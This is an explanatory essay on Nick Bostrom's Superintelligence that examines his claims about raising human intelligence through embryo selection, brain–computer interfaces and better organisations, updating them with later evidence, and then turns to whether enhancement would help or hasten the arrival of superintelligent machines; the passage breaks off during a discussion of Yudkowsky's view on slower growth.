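# Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence on enhancing human minds and the order of technologies

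## How far did Bostrom think human intelligence could be raised?

*Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* is a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford. He uses "superintelligence" for an intellect that greatly outperforms the best current human minds across many very general cognitive domains. Most of the book is about machine superintelligence. Bostrom thinks machines might go from roughly human level to superintelligence very quickly, which he calls an intelligence explosion. The control problem is how to ensure that such a machine is safe and does what its makers intend. Failing to solve it would be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently ruining humanity's future.

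Chapter 2 surveys five paths to superintelligence. One is to build artificial intelligence. Another is whole brain emulation, in which engineers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and run a working copy of it as software. The other three start from existing people: improving biological cognition, through genetics or other means; developing brain–computer interfaces; and improving the networks and organisations that link people.

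Bostrom ranks five paths to superintelligence on pages 50 and 51. He thinks AI will plausibly get to true superintelligence first. Emulation has some chance of getting there first, but he expects partial emulations to teach programmers enough about the brain to build AI before anyone runs a complete emulation. He calls biological enhancement clearly feasible, but slow and likely to produce relatively weak forms of superintelligence at best. Networks and organisations might also reach a weak form in the long run, but he thinks they will more likely play a supporting role. He considers brain–computer interfaces an unlikely source, chiefly because surgery is dangerous and we can already get most of the benefits by using our eyes and ears to interact with computers.

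Bostrom thought human intelligence could be raised a great deal, but that its limit was still low compared with that of machines. He notes on page 44 that even the transistors of 2014 worked on a timescale ten million times shorter than that of neurons.

### Food, schooling and drugs

Bostrom spends little time on familiar methods such as better nutrition, schooling and the removal of lead. He expects modest gains from them where people already eat and study reasonably well, and larger gains where there is real deprivation. He cites an estimate that severe iodine deficiency lowers IQ by about 12.5 points on average. Iodised salt prevents the deficiency for a few cents per person per year.

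Bostrom is more sceptical about drugs. Studies of supposed cognitive enhancers typically report improvements of 10–20% on tests of memory or attention, and he doubts that these gains last or carry over to real work. He also argues that if a simple chemical change could make a healthy brain much more intelligent, it would probably have evolved already. He makes an exception for changes whose drawbacks would have been too great for our ancestors, such as making the brain burn more glucose, and suggests looking for useful drugs among them.

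### Choosing among embryos

Bostrom thinks large gains could come from genetics. In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics already test embryos for disorders caused by a single gene, such as Huntington's disease. Embryo selection for intelligence would extend this practice to a trait that thousands of genetic variants influence, each very slightly. Researchers collect DNA and intelligence test results from many people and estimate how strongly each variant is associated with the results. They then add up the estimates for the variants in each embryo's genome to get its polygenic score, and parents choose the embryo with the highest score. This method doesn't require anyone to understand what the variants do in the brain.

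Bostrom takes his figures from "Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement", a 2014 paper he wrote with Carl Shulman. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Shulman had been a research fellow, announced the preprint in *New Paper* (2013).

The calculation starts with how much a couple's embryos differ in predicted IQ. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, which makes a variance of 225. Shulman and Bostrom suppose that common genetic variants account for half of this variance, that their effects add up, and that we know all of those effects. Only half of such genetic variance is between siblings, so the variance among the embryos is a quarter of 225, or about 56. Their predicted IQs therefore form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, the square root of that variance.

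What remains is a question about random draws. If you draw *n* numbers from a standard normal distribution (average 0, standard deviation 1), how large will the largest be, on average? Multiply the answer by 7.5 and you have the gain over picking an embryo at random:

gain = 7.5 × expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws

| Selection | Expected maximum | Gain in IQ points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 embryos | 0.56 | 4.2 |
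| 1 in 10 | 1.54 | 11.5 |
| 1 in 100 | 2.51 | 18.8 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.24 | 24.3 |

Returns diminish steeply, since going from 2 embryos to 100 multiplies the gain by only about four and a half. An IVF procedure typically produced fewer than ten embryos when Bostrom wrote, so even the second row is optimistic, and the last two would require a new source of eggs.

These are maximum gains, because nobody has complete knowledge of the variants. Partial knowledge goes further than one might guess, though. The spread of *predicted* IQ depends on the square root of the variance that the score explains, so the gain does too:

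gain = 7.5 × √(share of variance explained ÷ 0.5) × expected maximum

A score that explained 12.5% of the variance, a quarter of what the table assumes, would give half the gains. A 2013 study reported a score that explained 2.5%, which would multiply the gain from selecting 1 embryo in 10 by √0.05, or about 0.22, leaving 2.6 points. *SRG 4*, a reading-group guide to this part of the book, cited studies that could predict only 1 or 2% of the variance. Embryo selection for intelligence was therefore close to useless in practice when the book came out, and Bostrom's case depended on the data improving.

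### What the predictors can do now

The data did get better. In September 2026, the American start-up Nucleus Genomics presented a new model that explains about 19% of the variation in cognitive scores within families, according to Radar Digital's *Nucleus Genomics offers embryo selection by estimated IQ*. The company tested it on roughly 40,000 siblings of European ancestry in the UK Biobank, a large research database. Nucleus calculates an average difference of 14.3 IQ points between the highest- and lowest-scoring of ten embryos. Comparing the highest-scoring embryo with an average one is more useful, because parents wouldn't deliberately choose the lowest. The company estimates that difference at 7.2 points, close to the 7.1 that the formula above gives for a model explaining 19% of the variation.

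A rival firm, Herasight, entered the market in 2025 and accused Nucleus of making misleading and unreliable predictions. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* described Herasight's own predictor as worth 6 to 9 extra points.

Sceptics use much the same arithmetic with smaller inputs. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, an essay that predates the 2026 models, used a large study of siblings to set 14% of the variance as the most that any score could explain within families. That caps the gain from ten embryos at about 6 IQ points. The best score at the time explained 4.9% and would have given about 3.5 points. Gwern's *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, which used 2016–2017 data, put the share that common variants can explain at over 33%, for a ceiling of about 9 points.

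| Share of variance explained | Where the figure comes from | Gain, best of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | Best claim in 2013 | 2.6 |
| 4.9% | Score available to the sceptical essay | 3.5 |
| 14% | The essay's ceiling | 6 |
| 19% | Nucleus, 2026 | 7.2 |
| 33% | Gwern's ceiling | 9 |
| 50% | Shulman and Bostrom's assumption | 11.5 |

Noise in the tests is probably much of the reason a company can explain 19% of the variance when the ceiling is 14%. The UK Biobank's main reasoning test has 13 questions and takes a few minutes, and people's results vary a good deal from one sitting to the next (the correlation is about 0.61). Among 4,642 pairs of siblings in that database, one commercial score had a within-family correlation of 0.355 with the test results, or about 13% of the variance. Correcting for the noise raises the correlation to 0.456, or 21% of the variance, which increases the formula's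 result from 5.8 points to 7.4.

The correction is reasonable in principle, because parents care about ability rather than performance on a short quiz, and other statistical methods gave nearly the same answer. But the makers treat how they calculate their score as a trade secret, so outsiders cannot reproduce it. For couples of European ancestry, a gain of 6 or 7 points from ten usable embryos seems a fair estimate, which is a little over half of Bostrom's maximum. The gain would be lower for others, because the same commercial score kept about 66% of its strength among African American children and 59% among East Asian American children, though the East Asian American group was small.

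Nobody has checked any of this on children born after such selection, but companies sell it. Nucleus offers to screen embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and predict height, body mass index, eye colour and intelligence, according to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents*. In September 2026 the National Advertising Division, which polices American advertising on the industry's behalf, found that the company's evidence did not show that Nucleus could identify which embryo would have the highest adult IQ. Nucleus will appeal, according to The Biotech Times' *NAD recommends Nucleus Genomics modify embryo screening ad claims* (2026).

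The American Society for Reproductive Medicine said in December 2025 that polygenic screening lacks the evidence of safety and efficacy needed for clinical use, and that selecting for intelligence or height falls outside reproductive medicine. ESHRE, the European fertility society, backs a 2021 statement by European geneticists that called clinical use of polygenic scores unproven and unethical. Early-career behavioural geneticists have objected that firms sell IQ screening despite "known validity issues", the University of Oxford reported. However, *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do* (Porneso, 2026) describes a divide among scientists. Governments also differ on polygenic selection, which Britain, Germany and France ban, with loopholes, according to Live Science (2026).

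ESHRE's main scientific objection is that the margin of error for any one embryo is so wide that individual predictions are "highly unreliable". The sceptical essay similarly notes that when a person retakes an IQ test after 30 days, the score differs by 8 points on average. This is a strong objection for a couple deciding whether to pay, but it matters less to Bostrom's question, which is about averages over large numbers of people. An average rise of 7 points across a population would greatly increase the number of people at the top of the range, even if nobody could tell which children had benefited.

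For that to happen, a great many parents would have to take part. In his scenarios on page 40, Bostrom calls the effect of 1-in-10 selection "socially negligible" over one generation if only 0.25% of births involve it. If 10% do, he imagines that a large fraction of Harvard undergraduates would be enhanced.

### Many generations in a dish

A single round of selection soon runs out of variation to work with. Selecting again among the offspring of the chosen embryos brings new combinations of genes, so ten rounds of 1-in-10 selection achieve far more than one round of 1-in-100. The trouble is that each human generation takes twenty or thirty years. Iterated embryo selection would avoid the wait by breeding in the laboratory. EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection* credits Shulman with first describing the current form of the idea, in 2009. Bostrom gives four steps on page 38:

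1. Genotype a number of embryos and select those with more of the desired variants.
2. Extract stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, which should take six months or less.
3. Cross the new sperm and eggs to make new embryos.
4. Repeat until large genetic changes have accumulated.

Ten generations might then take only a few years. In principle, laboratories would need to do this only once, because they could use the resulting cell lines to produce any number of enhanced embryos. The method depends on making human eggs and sperm from stem cells, which was not possible when Bostrom wrote. For the steps, Bostrom cites the work of Robert Sparrow, who calls the procedure "in vitro eugenics" in the abstract reproduced in *New article on in vitro iterated embryo selection*.

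Bostrom estimates that five generations of 1-in-10 selection would raise IQ by less than 65 points, and ten generations by less than 130. He thinks the average person conceived this way might match or somewhat surpass the most intelligent human who has ever lived. A large population of such people, with suitable education and institutions, might in his view form a collective superintelligence.

This part of the argument is much weaker than the single-round calculation. Both bounds work out to a constant 13 points per generation, with no diminishing returns, which is why Bostrom writes "less than" in front of them. IQ also means little at 130 points above average, because it compares people with a population. That score is 8.7 standard deviations above average, while the highest among eight billion people should be a little over six. No test has norms for scores beyond that, and no data show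 that the genetic variants behind differences among ordinary people keep adding up when one genome holds nearly all of the good ones.

The predictor also becomes less accurate as the rounds go on. Researchers fit polygenic scores to living people, in whom a measured genetic marker usually sits close to the variant that affects the trait, and every round of crossing separates some of these pairs. Nobody could correct the score along the way, because none of the intermediate embryos grows into a person who can be tested. Breeders have changed farm animals enormously, as defenders of selection often point out, but breeders can measure the animals in each generation and, as the sceptical essay notes, they also control the environment.

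The same essay also discusses side effects. Genetic influences on IQ overlap somewhat with those on autism (a genetic correlation of 0.21), and choosing the best of ten embryos for educational attainment could raise the relative risk of bipolar disorder by a factor of about 1.4. However, among American nine- and ten-year-olds, higher values of the commercial score described above were not associated with more autistic symptoms. This finding strengthens the case for one round of selection, but it provides little evidence about ten rounds, over which even a weak link could build up into a large change.

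The essay also reports a stranger finding from UK Biobank data, a correlation of −0.59 between variants' effects on a child's own IQ and their apparent effects through the parents. The essay's favoured explanation is that the scores contain errors nobody yet understands, though it also mentions that gains might partly reverse in later generations.

Bostrom adds that the procedure risks inbreeding. Avoiding this would require either many donors or using some of the selection to remove harmful recessive genes rather than to raise intelligence. Either way, the child would be less closely related to its parents.

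He also considers genetic "spell-checking", which means synthesising an embryo's genome without the hundreds of slightly harmful mutations that each person carries. He thinks the resulting person might have an exceptional mind and exceptional health, though nobody could yet synthesise a whole human genome for use in reproduction.

### Networks and organisations

Groups can become more intelligent while their members stay the same. On page 48 Bostrom says that a group is limited by its members' abilities, by the difficulty of passing information between them, and by organisational problems such as status games, mission creep, and people hiding or falsifying what they know. Writing and printing made communication easier, and he expects the internet to make it easier still, especially through better tools for deliberation and for combining many people's judgments. He also suggests subsidised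 prediction markets, in which people bet on scientific and social questions and the prices serve as forecasts. Reliable lie detectors would help, if anyone can make them, and detectors of *self*-deception might help more. A more ordinary option is to educate and connect more of the people already alive.

Bostrom takes seriously, up to a point, the idea that the internet might one day "wake up", though not by accident. Years of work on search, data formats and software agents might leave the network one ingredient short of a unified intelligence, and someone might then supply that ingredient. But he says this would be a form of the AI path. Commenters on *SRG 4* debated the same issue for organisations. One held that a team of people with ever better AI tools has no upper limit to its intelligence, and another replied that most of the superintelligence would then come from the AI.

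Bostrom expects improvements to organisations to matter sooner than genetic ones, because they happen continually and don't require waiting for children to grow up. He also expects their benefits to be narrower. Being bigger and better run helps an organisation solve problems that people can divide into parts. It helps less when a problem requires one mind to grasp something no current mind can, which is where smarter individuals would help.

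### Why he expects no sudden jump

In chapter 4 Bostrom offers a formula for how fast any of these paths could go:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into making a system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Bostrom has no units for either quantity and treats the formula relating them as qualitative, but he uses it to compare the paths on pages 66 and 67.

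Bostrom argues that raising intelligence through nutrition and education gets harder as the worst deprivation disappears. With genetics, he expects progress to be very hard while the only method is breeding people over many generations, easier with cheap genetic testing and iterated embryo selection, and harder again once the best existing variants are in use. Enhancement through brain implants is very hard at first. Organisations are also hard to improve. A vast effort already goes into running them better, and he guesses that it raises humanity's total capacity by no more than a couple of percent a year.

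An intelligence explosion needs feedback, in which a system supplies more of the optimization power for its own next improvement as it becomes more intelligent. A machine that can rewrite itself might repeat this cycle very fast. Enhanced people could repeat it too, since some would become better geneticists, but each cycle would take at least the twenty years or so that a child needs to grow up.

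## Why did he expect little from brain–computer interfaces?

A brain–computer interface passes signals directly between a brain and a computer. Bostrom mainly discusses implants, whose electrodes a surgeon places in or on the brain. On page 45 he doubts that people will widely use them as enhancements "any time soon". That forecast depends on surgery, cost and demand, so a good enough device could overturn it. When he ranks the five paths on page 51, he also judges implants an unlikely source of superintelligence. This could remain true even if millions of healthy people had them, because it depends on what limits human thought.

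He was arguing against the popular idea that people must join with computers to keep up with them. In his notes he quotes the physicist Stephen Hawking, who in 2001 urged the rapid development of direct connections so that artificial brains would contribute to human intelligence "rather than opposing it". The inventor Ray Kurzweil agreed. Elon Musk, who founded the implant company Neuralink in 2016, has since become the best-known advocate. In *The Merge*, the journalist Ashlee Vance reports that people in Silicon Valley call the hoped-for union of human and artificial intelligence "the Merge". In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, the biologists Zheng and Meister (2024) quote Musk's argument that people have "a bandwidth problem" because fingers are too slow.

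### Who would have the operation?

Bostrom starts with the medical risks of infection, bleeding, displaced electrodes and cognitive decline. His example is deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, in which an implant sends a current into the subthalamic nucleus, a small region deep in the brain. This is about the simplest kind of brain implant, and it can work spectacularly. He describes a video of a patient who sits slumped and immobile until the current comes on, then stands up, walks across the room and does a pirouette.

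The same treatment also impairs cognition. In the study he cites, Smeding and colleagues (2006) tested about a hundred patients before surgery and six months after it, and compared them with a smaller group of Parkinson's patients who had no operation. The patients with implants declined more in verbal fluency, selective attention, colour naming and verbal memory, and reported more cognitive complaints. They had a brain disease and received constant stimulation, so we can't infer from these results what would happen to a healthy person whose implant only records. But the results show that an implant can succeed at its main purpose and still weaken some of the abilities that an enhancement should improve.

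A person with a severe disability might reasonably accept that trade. Bostrom thinks a healthy person would want a very large benefit before accepting it, and that large benefits are much harder to provide to healthy people. An implant for a deaf or paralysed patient replaces a broken connection, whereas a healthy person's connections already work. A computer outside the body can give a healthy person most of what an implant could, more cheaply and safely, and is easier to upgrade. As an example of how implants can go wrong, Zheng and Meister describe companies that made retinal implants and then went out of business, leaving patients with abandoned hardware in their eyes.

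His forecast about use has held up so far. The researcher Hong Bo said in November that about 120 people in China have had an implant for more than a month, according to 澎湃新闻's *今年是中国脑机接口的临床应用元年* (2026). Neuralink reports more than 30 participants. Its American rival Synchron had reported ten by November 2025, according to the trade site 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). That makes roughly 160 people, plus some in academic trials.

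These devices are becoming ordinary medical products. Chu reports in *2026 marks critical turning point for BCI technology* that China approved the first invasive one for clinical use in March 2026. It uses brain signals to drive an air-powered glove, which lets some people with spinal cord injuries grip objects. Doctors had written 12 commercial prescriptions for it by November. That month the US Food and Drug Administration allowed Neuralink to begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. People with ALS, a disease that causes progressive paralysis, may be eligible. Silverman notes in *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* that the implant remains investigational.

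A healthy volunteer still couldn't get a reliable estimate of the risk of an implant. Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, reviews reports of neurological and wound complications around surgery, effects of stimulation, changes in the devices and their materials, and the loss of functions that participants had come to depend on. Because the groups of patients are small and sometimes overlap, and long-term monitoring is incomplete, Tu warns against treating any type of implant as generally safe. Bostrom worried that electrodes might move, and this happened to Neuralink's first patient, Noland Arbaugh. In the weeks after his operation in January 2024, some of the fine threads that carry the electrodes pulled out of his brain tissue, and the company changed its software to recover the lost performance.

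All of the programmes above are for patients. One healthy person, the neurologist Phil Kennedy, paid a surgeon in Belize to put electrodes in his brain in 2014. He wanted data for his research on speech rather than a better mind. He temporarily lost the ability to speak after the surgery.

### Is the connection too slow?

Bostrom believes that the mind is slow and its connection to the outside world is fast, the reverse of what Musk's argument assumes. On page 45 he says the human retina transmits nearly 10 million bits per second, and that the brain already has a visual cortex adapted to extracting meaning from them. Feeding in more data would do little for thinking or learning unless someone also upgraded the neural machinery that makes sense of it. Since that machinery is almost the whole brain, replacing it would amount to building artificial general intelligence, which would not need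 to be implanted in a person.

The retina figure is rough. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, explain that it comes from recordings of guinea-pig cells. These gave about 875,000 bits per second for that animal's retina, which researchers then scaled up to the million or so output fibres of a human one. *The restless brain* puts the figure at only 1 million, while Zheng and Meister allow for up to 100 million. Bostrom's argument holds despite this hundredfold disagreement, because people act on so little of what they see.

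Zheng and Meister estimate how little. They count the distinctions that matter to a task and ask how many of them a person makes per second. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or 2 a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit of information, so:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

The fingers don't seem to be the bottleneck, because the rate stays low even when the hands have almost nothing to do. Zheng and Meister look at people who memorise a Rubik's cube and then solve it blindfolded. The cube has about 2^65 arrangements, so identifying one takes 65 bits. A record holder memorised the cube in about 5.5 seconds, which is 11.8 bits per second. A champion who memorised a shuffled deck of cards managed about 18 bits per second. Across the tasks Zheng and Meister survey, the rates range from about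 5 bits per second for memorising binary digits to as many as 50 for recognising objects, so the famous figure of 10 is best read as an order of magnitude.

They conclude that Musk's brain would communicate through an implant at about 10 bits per second, and that he could use a telephone instead.

The neuroscientists Sauerbrei and Pruszynski, whose reply Xie and Alanwar summarise, object that the limit seems to apply to deliberate thought but not to the unconscious control of movement, which engages most of the neurons in the central nervous system. Walking or recovering from a stumble involves far more information than choosing the next word. But Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the argument was "pretty airtight" for conscious tasks. Since Bostrom's question is mostly about deliberate thought, the objection doesn't help Musk's case much.

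A more important gap, according to Jiang's *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026), is that all of these rates come from people using natural bodies on fixed tasks, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings, which nobody has measured. The rates also don't measure the quality of thought, since a chess move carries about 5 bits whether a beginner or a grandmaster chooses it. Zheng and Meister's evidence is therefore good support for Bostrom's claim that a wider connection would not make people much more intelligent, but it leaves open whether a device could improve the thinking between input and output.

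### Reading speech from the brain

When Bostrom wrote, paralysed patients could use implants to type a few words per minute by selecting letters on a screen. He imagined a later version that would read internal speech from Broca's area, a region involved in producing language. He thought this might help some disabled people but would give a healthy person little more than a microphone with speech recognition does.

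The technology has improved a great deal since then. The table uses speeds that Zheng and Meister report and converts them all to bits by the method they apply to the typist.

| Method | Words per minute | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Implants when Bostrom wrote | a few | under 0.5 |
| Implant decoding imagined handwriting, 2021 | 18 | 1.5 |
| Implant decoding attempted speech, 2023 | 62 | 5 |
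| Expert typist | 120 | 10 |
| Person narrating a presentation | 160 | 13 |

Accuracy matters as well as speed. The 2023 speech implant got roughly a quarter of the words wrong with a large vocabulary. In 2024 a team at the University of California, Davis, reported an implant that got 97.5% of words right for a man with ALS, at about 32 words per minute. Neuralink has a speech trial too, and its implant has turned a patient's imagined speech into sound in the patient's voice from before the illness. Myle reports in *Neuralink's Brain Implant Turned Imagined Speech Into Audible Words* that peer-reviewed data are still to come.

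This part of Bostrom's discussion has dated the most. Implants now allow more than slow, painstaking spelling, in large part because AI decoders can make sense of noisy signals by predicting which words are likely to come next. This is an enormous improvement for people who cannot speak. The comparison with a microphone still holds for everyone else, because even a perfect decoder of intended speech would only match the speed of speech.

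To do better, an implant would have to identify words before the speaker produces them. Jiang thinks this is partly possible, since a system could predict intended words, so that the user makes fewer selections, and correct errors before anything is output. More electrodes would help up to a point, but they would also pick up words that the person is reading silently, considering, or deliberately holding back. Several candidate words may be active in the language system, and only the user can confirm which one he or she means. Jiang expects this confirmation to take up more of the time as decoding improves, so that each increase in recording capacity improves communication by less.

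Bostrom also mentions the Orwellian overtones of a listening device inside the skull, and better decoding makes this privacy problem worse. The convenience of silent, hands-free dictation seems a weak reason to have brain surgery.

### Sending thoughts without words

Some enthusiasts hope to skip language and copy a concept, or a whole area of expertise, from one brain to another. Bostrom explains on pages 46 and 47 why he doubts this. Computers can exchange files because they use standard formats, but each brain develops its own way of representing ideas, depending on its genes, its experiences and chance. The neurons that represent a concept in one brain therefore don't map simply onto those that represent it in another. Language gets round this by putting thoughts into symbols that both people know how to interpret.

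A machine might do the packaging and unpackaging instead. It would have to read from and write to perhaps billions of individual neurons, and translate in real time between one brain's firing patterns and equivalent patterns in another. Bostrom thinks this is probably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general AI. He adds that people who understood the brain in enough detail to do this could seemingly build brain-like AI directly.

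Research that Xie and Alanwar review supports him on individual differences. When researchers studied what 100 people meant by common nouns such as "penguin", they found between 5 and 13 measurably different meanings, though each person assumed that others shared theirs. But the same review also describes a good deal of shared structure. Speakers of English, Chinese and French who heard the same story showed brain activity in one shared conceptual space. Researchers can also use a language model's internal representations to track a word from the speaker's brain, where it appears before the person says it, to the listener's brain afterwards. Models can also decode continuous language from brain scans.

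So a machine can learn a rough mapping from examples without anyone first understanding the neural code, which weakens Bostrom's claim that a translator would require a detailed theory of the brain. So far this has worked only for meaning that people can already put into words, which is the kind that least needs an implant. Expertise is harder to transfer. According to Jiang, copying a pianist's skill would require the pattern from one brain to fit the recipient's hands, muscle control, senses and way of correcting errors, all at once.

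The comparison with general AI also means something different now. In 2014 it implied that a translator would have to wait for a breakthrough in AI. Now that very capable AI exists, the electrodes look like a bigger obstacle than the translator's intelligence. Neuralink's implant has about a thousand electrodes, far fewer than the brain's billions of neurons. But a translator that relies on advanced AI can't be a way for people to become superintelligent before machines do, so this change doesn't weaken Bostrom's conclusion on page 51.

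### Changing how the brain works

The evidence for implants that Bostrom finds most promising comes from work on rats and has little to do with bandwidth. Two 2012 papers, one by Berger and colleagues and one by Hampson and colleagues, described an implant for the rat hippocampus, a region important for memory. The rats had to remember which of two levers to press. One or two dozen electrodes recorded activity in an area called CA3, and a processor learned to distinguish the pattern for "left lever" from the one for "right lever". It also learned how each pattern normally appears in the next area, CA1, and could reproduce it by stimulating a similar number of neurons there.

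The implant restored the rats' performance when the researchers blocked the natural connection between the areas. When the connection was working, the implant could send an unusually clear version of the pattern and make the rats better at the task than normal. This second result is real enhancement, though of a very simple kind.

Bostrom asks whether the method would work with more than a couple of memories, since the number of possible patterns grows extremely fast. He also asks whether the implant had hidden drawbacks, such as making the rats worse at generalising or at unlearning the rule when conditions changed. The hippocampus is a fairly easy place to start because signals between these two areas run mostly one way, while much of the cortex is full of feedback loops. Rats also can't write things down, and a person who can might gain nothing from the implant.

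In 2018 Hampson, Berger and colleagues reported trying the idea in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in the hippocampus for medical reasons. The team recorded each patient's hippocampal activity during successful memory trials, built a model of it, and stimulated the hippocampus with patterns from that model. Memory for images improved by 37% over short delays and 35% over longer ones. The result is impressive, and it partly answers whether the method can handle more than two memories. However, epilepsy often damages memory, so the stimulation may have been repairing a deficit. The tests were also short, and they don't show whether a healthy person would learn more in a year of using such a device.

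Bostrom also considers the hope that the implant could be fairly simple because the brain would learn to use it, much as an infant's brain learns to interpret signals from the eyes. He replies on page 48 that a brain able to do this could learn just as well from a pattern on the retina or a sound in the ear. There is good evidence that brains are this flexible. Xie and Alanwar cite an experiment in which blind people learned to see with a camera that sent its image to the skin of their backs. Bostrom's reply works well against devices that deliver new information, but less well against the memory implant, because no screen or loudspeaker could directly replace a device that alters signals between two parts of the brain.

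The best case for implants as enhancement follows from that difference. A device that strengthened memory, steadied attention or sped up learning would improve the slow part of the system without needing to carry millions of bits per second. AI could fit the stimulation to each person's brain. Jiang accepts that stimulation might guide the brain's rewiring and speed up learning, but rejects the idea of instant skills. If surgeons could insert such a device through a blood vessel at a low and well-measured risk, some healthy people might want one.

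Even people who sell implants tend to defend them on grounds other than making people smarter. Matt Angle, writing for the implant maker Paradromics in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, grants that more sensory input is unlikely to make people think faster. He defends high-bandwidth devices for the experience and control they offer. A blind person may want to see a face rather than hear a description of it, and a paralysed person may want to move a robotic arm rather than tell it what to do. Angle also hopes for non-medical uses, and suggests that signals sent to the right level of the brain could feel rich without carrying much data. These are good reasons to build better implants, and they might one day persuade healthy people to buy them. That would prove Bostrom's forecast about use wrong, but it wouldn't make anyone superintelligent.

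## Would smarter people handle the arrival of superintelligence better, or only bring it sooner?

Human enhancement could matter a great deal even if it never produced superintelligence itself. People who think better would probably build superintelligent machines sooner, and they might also be better at making them safe. Bostrom weighs these effects in chapter 14 (pages 229 to 236). He takes what he calls the impersonal perspective, which counts all possible people equally, so he focuses mainly on how enhancement would change existential risk.

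Bostrom starts from the principle of differential technological development, which he proposed in *Existential Risks* (2002). It calls for slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, so that the protective ones come first. Scientists often object that this is futile because somebody will develop any feasible technology sooner or later. Bostrom remarks that they almost never raise this objection when a policymaker wants to increase their funding. In a note, he compares research to pouring sand into a box. The sand eventually fills the box, but where you pour it determines where it piles up first.

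Cognitive enhancement is hard to classify under this principle. Smarter people would be more likely to solve the control problem, but they would have less time to do it if they also built superintelligence faster.

### When does speed matter?

Bostrom first imagines a "universal accelerator" that speeds up everything. If research went twice as fast, ageing, elections and asteroids would too, so history would take the same course.

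He then imagines a lever that speeds up only large-scale change, such as new technologies and political systems, while daily life continues at its usual pace. Pulling it the other way would slow large-scale change, so more generations would live and die between one era and the next. Enhancement might work rather like this lever, since smarter people would invent things faster but their daily lives would not speed up.

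Whether to speed up technological progress depends on the kind of danger. A state risk grows with time. The longer humanity remains vulnerable to asteroid impacts or nuclear war, for example, the more likely it is to suffer one. A step risk comes from a single transition, like crossing a minefield, and running across twice as fast doesn't halve it. Bostrom thinks creating superintelligence might be a step risk if the intelligence explosion is fast. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* notes that the philosopher Toby Ord calls step risks "transition risks".

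Some arithmetic shows how the two trade off. Let *h* be the background state risk per year, and *p* the step risk if the transition comes after *T* years:

chance of surviving both = (1 − *h*)^*T* × (1 − *p*)

Suppose another year of preparation would cut the step risk from 20% to 19%. The chance of surviving the step would rise from 80% to 81%, so waiting is worthwhile if the background risk for that year is below about 1.2%.

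Bostrom thinks the background risk is much lower than that. He says an existential catastrophe within a decade would be very unlikely if technology stayed as it was in 2014. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimates that a one-year delay would reduce AI risk by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural risk. Delay still reduces total risk when the risks from nuclear war, climate change and natural pandemics are included, though that comparison leaves out engineered pandemics. Bostrom concludes that the speed of large-scale change matters mainly because it affects how well prepared humanity is when it reaches the critical step.

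*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains, however, that in models of economic growth like Leopold Aschenbrenner's from 2020, richer societies care more about survival and spend more on safety. Faster growth may make each year more dangerous but leave fewer dangerous years, because society becomes rich enough to protect itself sooner. If enhancement speeds up growth, this is another point in its favour, provided that rich societies do spend the money on safety before the critical step.

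### Experience or insight?

Better preparation could mean having more years or using them better. Bostrom thinks the choice depends on what people need to learn.

Bostrom imagines a future weapon that would give every later war a one-in-ten chance of causing an existential catastrophe. Humanity would need to learn to avoid war before anyone built it. The countries of the European Union learned to live in peace only after centuries of fighting one another, and higher intelligence might not have helped them learn much faster. In that case enhancement would be harmful, because people would build the weapon sooner without learning to avoid war much sooner.

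He thinks the control problem is different. It calls for foresight, reasoning and theoretical insight. It has few useful precedents, and nobody can gain direct experience of an intelligence explosion until it is too late. The number of years available may therefore matter little in itself. He suggests that two other quantities matter:

- (a) how much intellectual progress people have made on the control problem by the time of the explosion;
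- (b) how much skill and intelligence they have at that time to apply the best solutions and improvise whatever is missing.

Enhancement clearly increases (b). Its effect on (a) is less clear. If the machines arrive early only because all thinking has sped up, people will have done the same amount of thinking in fewer years. But Bostrom gives two reasons to expect more progress on control. Control research may depend especially heavily on extreme intellectual ability, whereas the people building machines can learn more from trial and error. More capable people and societies are also more likely to realise that the control problem is important.

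Suppose, using invented numbers, that building superintelligence takes 100 units of research and that people complete 5 units a year, so it arrives in 20 years. Research on how to control it progresses at 2 units a year, reaching 40 by then. Now suppose that enhancing human minds makes research on building superintelligence 50% faster.

| Effect on control research | Years until the machines arrive | Control work done by then |
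|---|---|---|
| No enhancement at all | 20 | 40 |
| Also 50% faster | 13.3 | 40 |
| Twice as fast | 13.3 | 53 |
| No faster, because it depends on calendar time | 13.3 | 27 |

The last column follows a simple rule:

control work done = 40 × (speed-up of control research ÷ speed-up of machine research)

So (a) depends only on which kind of research speeds up more. If half of control research doubled in speed and the other half depended on calendar time, the total would come back to 40. If machine research sped up by only 20%, perhaps because it was limited by the supply of chips and electricity, and control research sped up by 50%, the total would be 50. The table leaves out (b). Twenty-seven units of control work might be worth more than 40 if more capable people were there to use them.

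### Does control research need more time or more talent?

The main dispute about this ratio began as an argument over economic growth. In *Do Earths with slower economic growth have a better chance at FAI?* (2013), MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that slower growth probably does improve the chance of "friendly AI" (FAI), meaning advanced AI that is safe and has good goals. He thought that work on FAI would depend on insights that build on one another, so adding researchers would help only so much, while people building unfriendly AI could divide the work more easily and make more use of raw computing power. Yudkowsky therefore wanted more time, and said he would prefer unfriendly AI to be due in 2055 rather than 2035.

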